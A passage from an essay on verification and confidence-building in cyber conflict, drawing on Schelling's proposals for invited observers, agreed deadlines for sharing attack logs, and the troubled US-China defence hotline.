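The observers would already have to be nearby. In *Arms Control* (1960), Schelling proposed a special surveillance force that would watch a rival's behaviour at the rival's invitation and report home at once through its own channels. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, a reprint of another 1960 essay), he adds that the two sides should settle in advance who contacts whom and what each would need to see. They could do this without trusting each other. Schelling notes that old despotisms exchanged hostages and even spies so that each side could get reliable information.

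A and B could agree on a time limit, such as six hours, for A to deliver its log after an attack. B would promise not to use force during that time unless another attack began. They could also agree on what B may conclude if the log is missing. This would make A's silence less ambiguous, but it would also give an outsider who wanted a war a reason to sabotage the recorder.

Observers can also learn too much. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds had once put a large part of America's B-36 bomber force out of action, and that it was better that the Soviet Union didn't know exactly when. B's observers inside A's cyber command might discover that A's defences were down for repairs. A would probably want to keep them out of the building until after an attack.

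The two sides would also have to keep talking when relations were at their worst. The United States and China agreed in 2008 to set up a hotline between their defence ministries. It was still not fully operational by 2017, according to *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, and China had apparently cut it off twice for long periods in protest at American actions. If B cut off its hotline with A after losing its radar, A would have no quick way to deliver its log.
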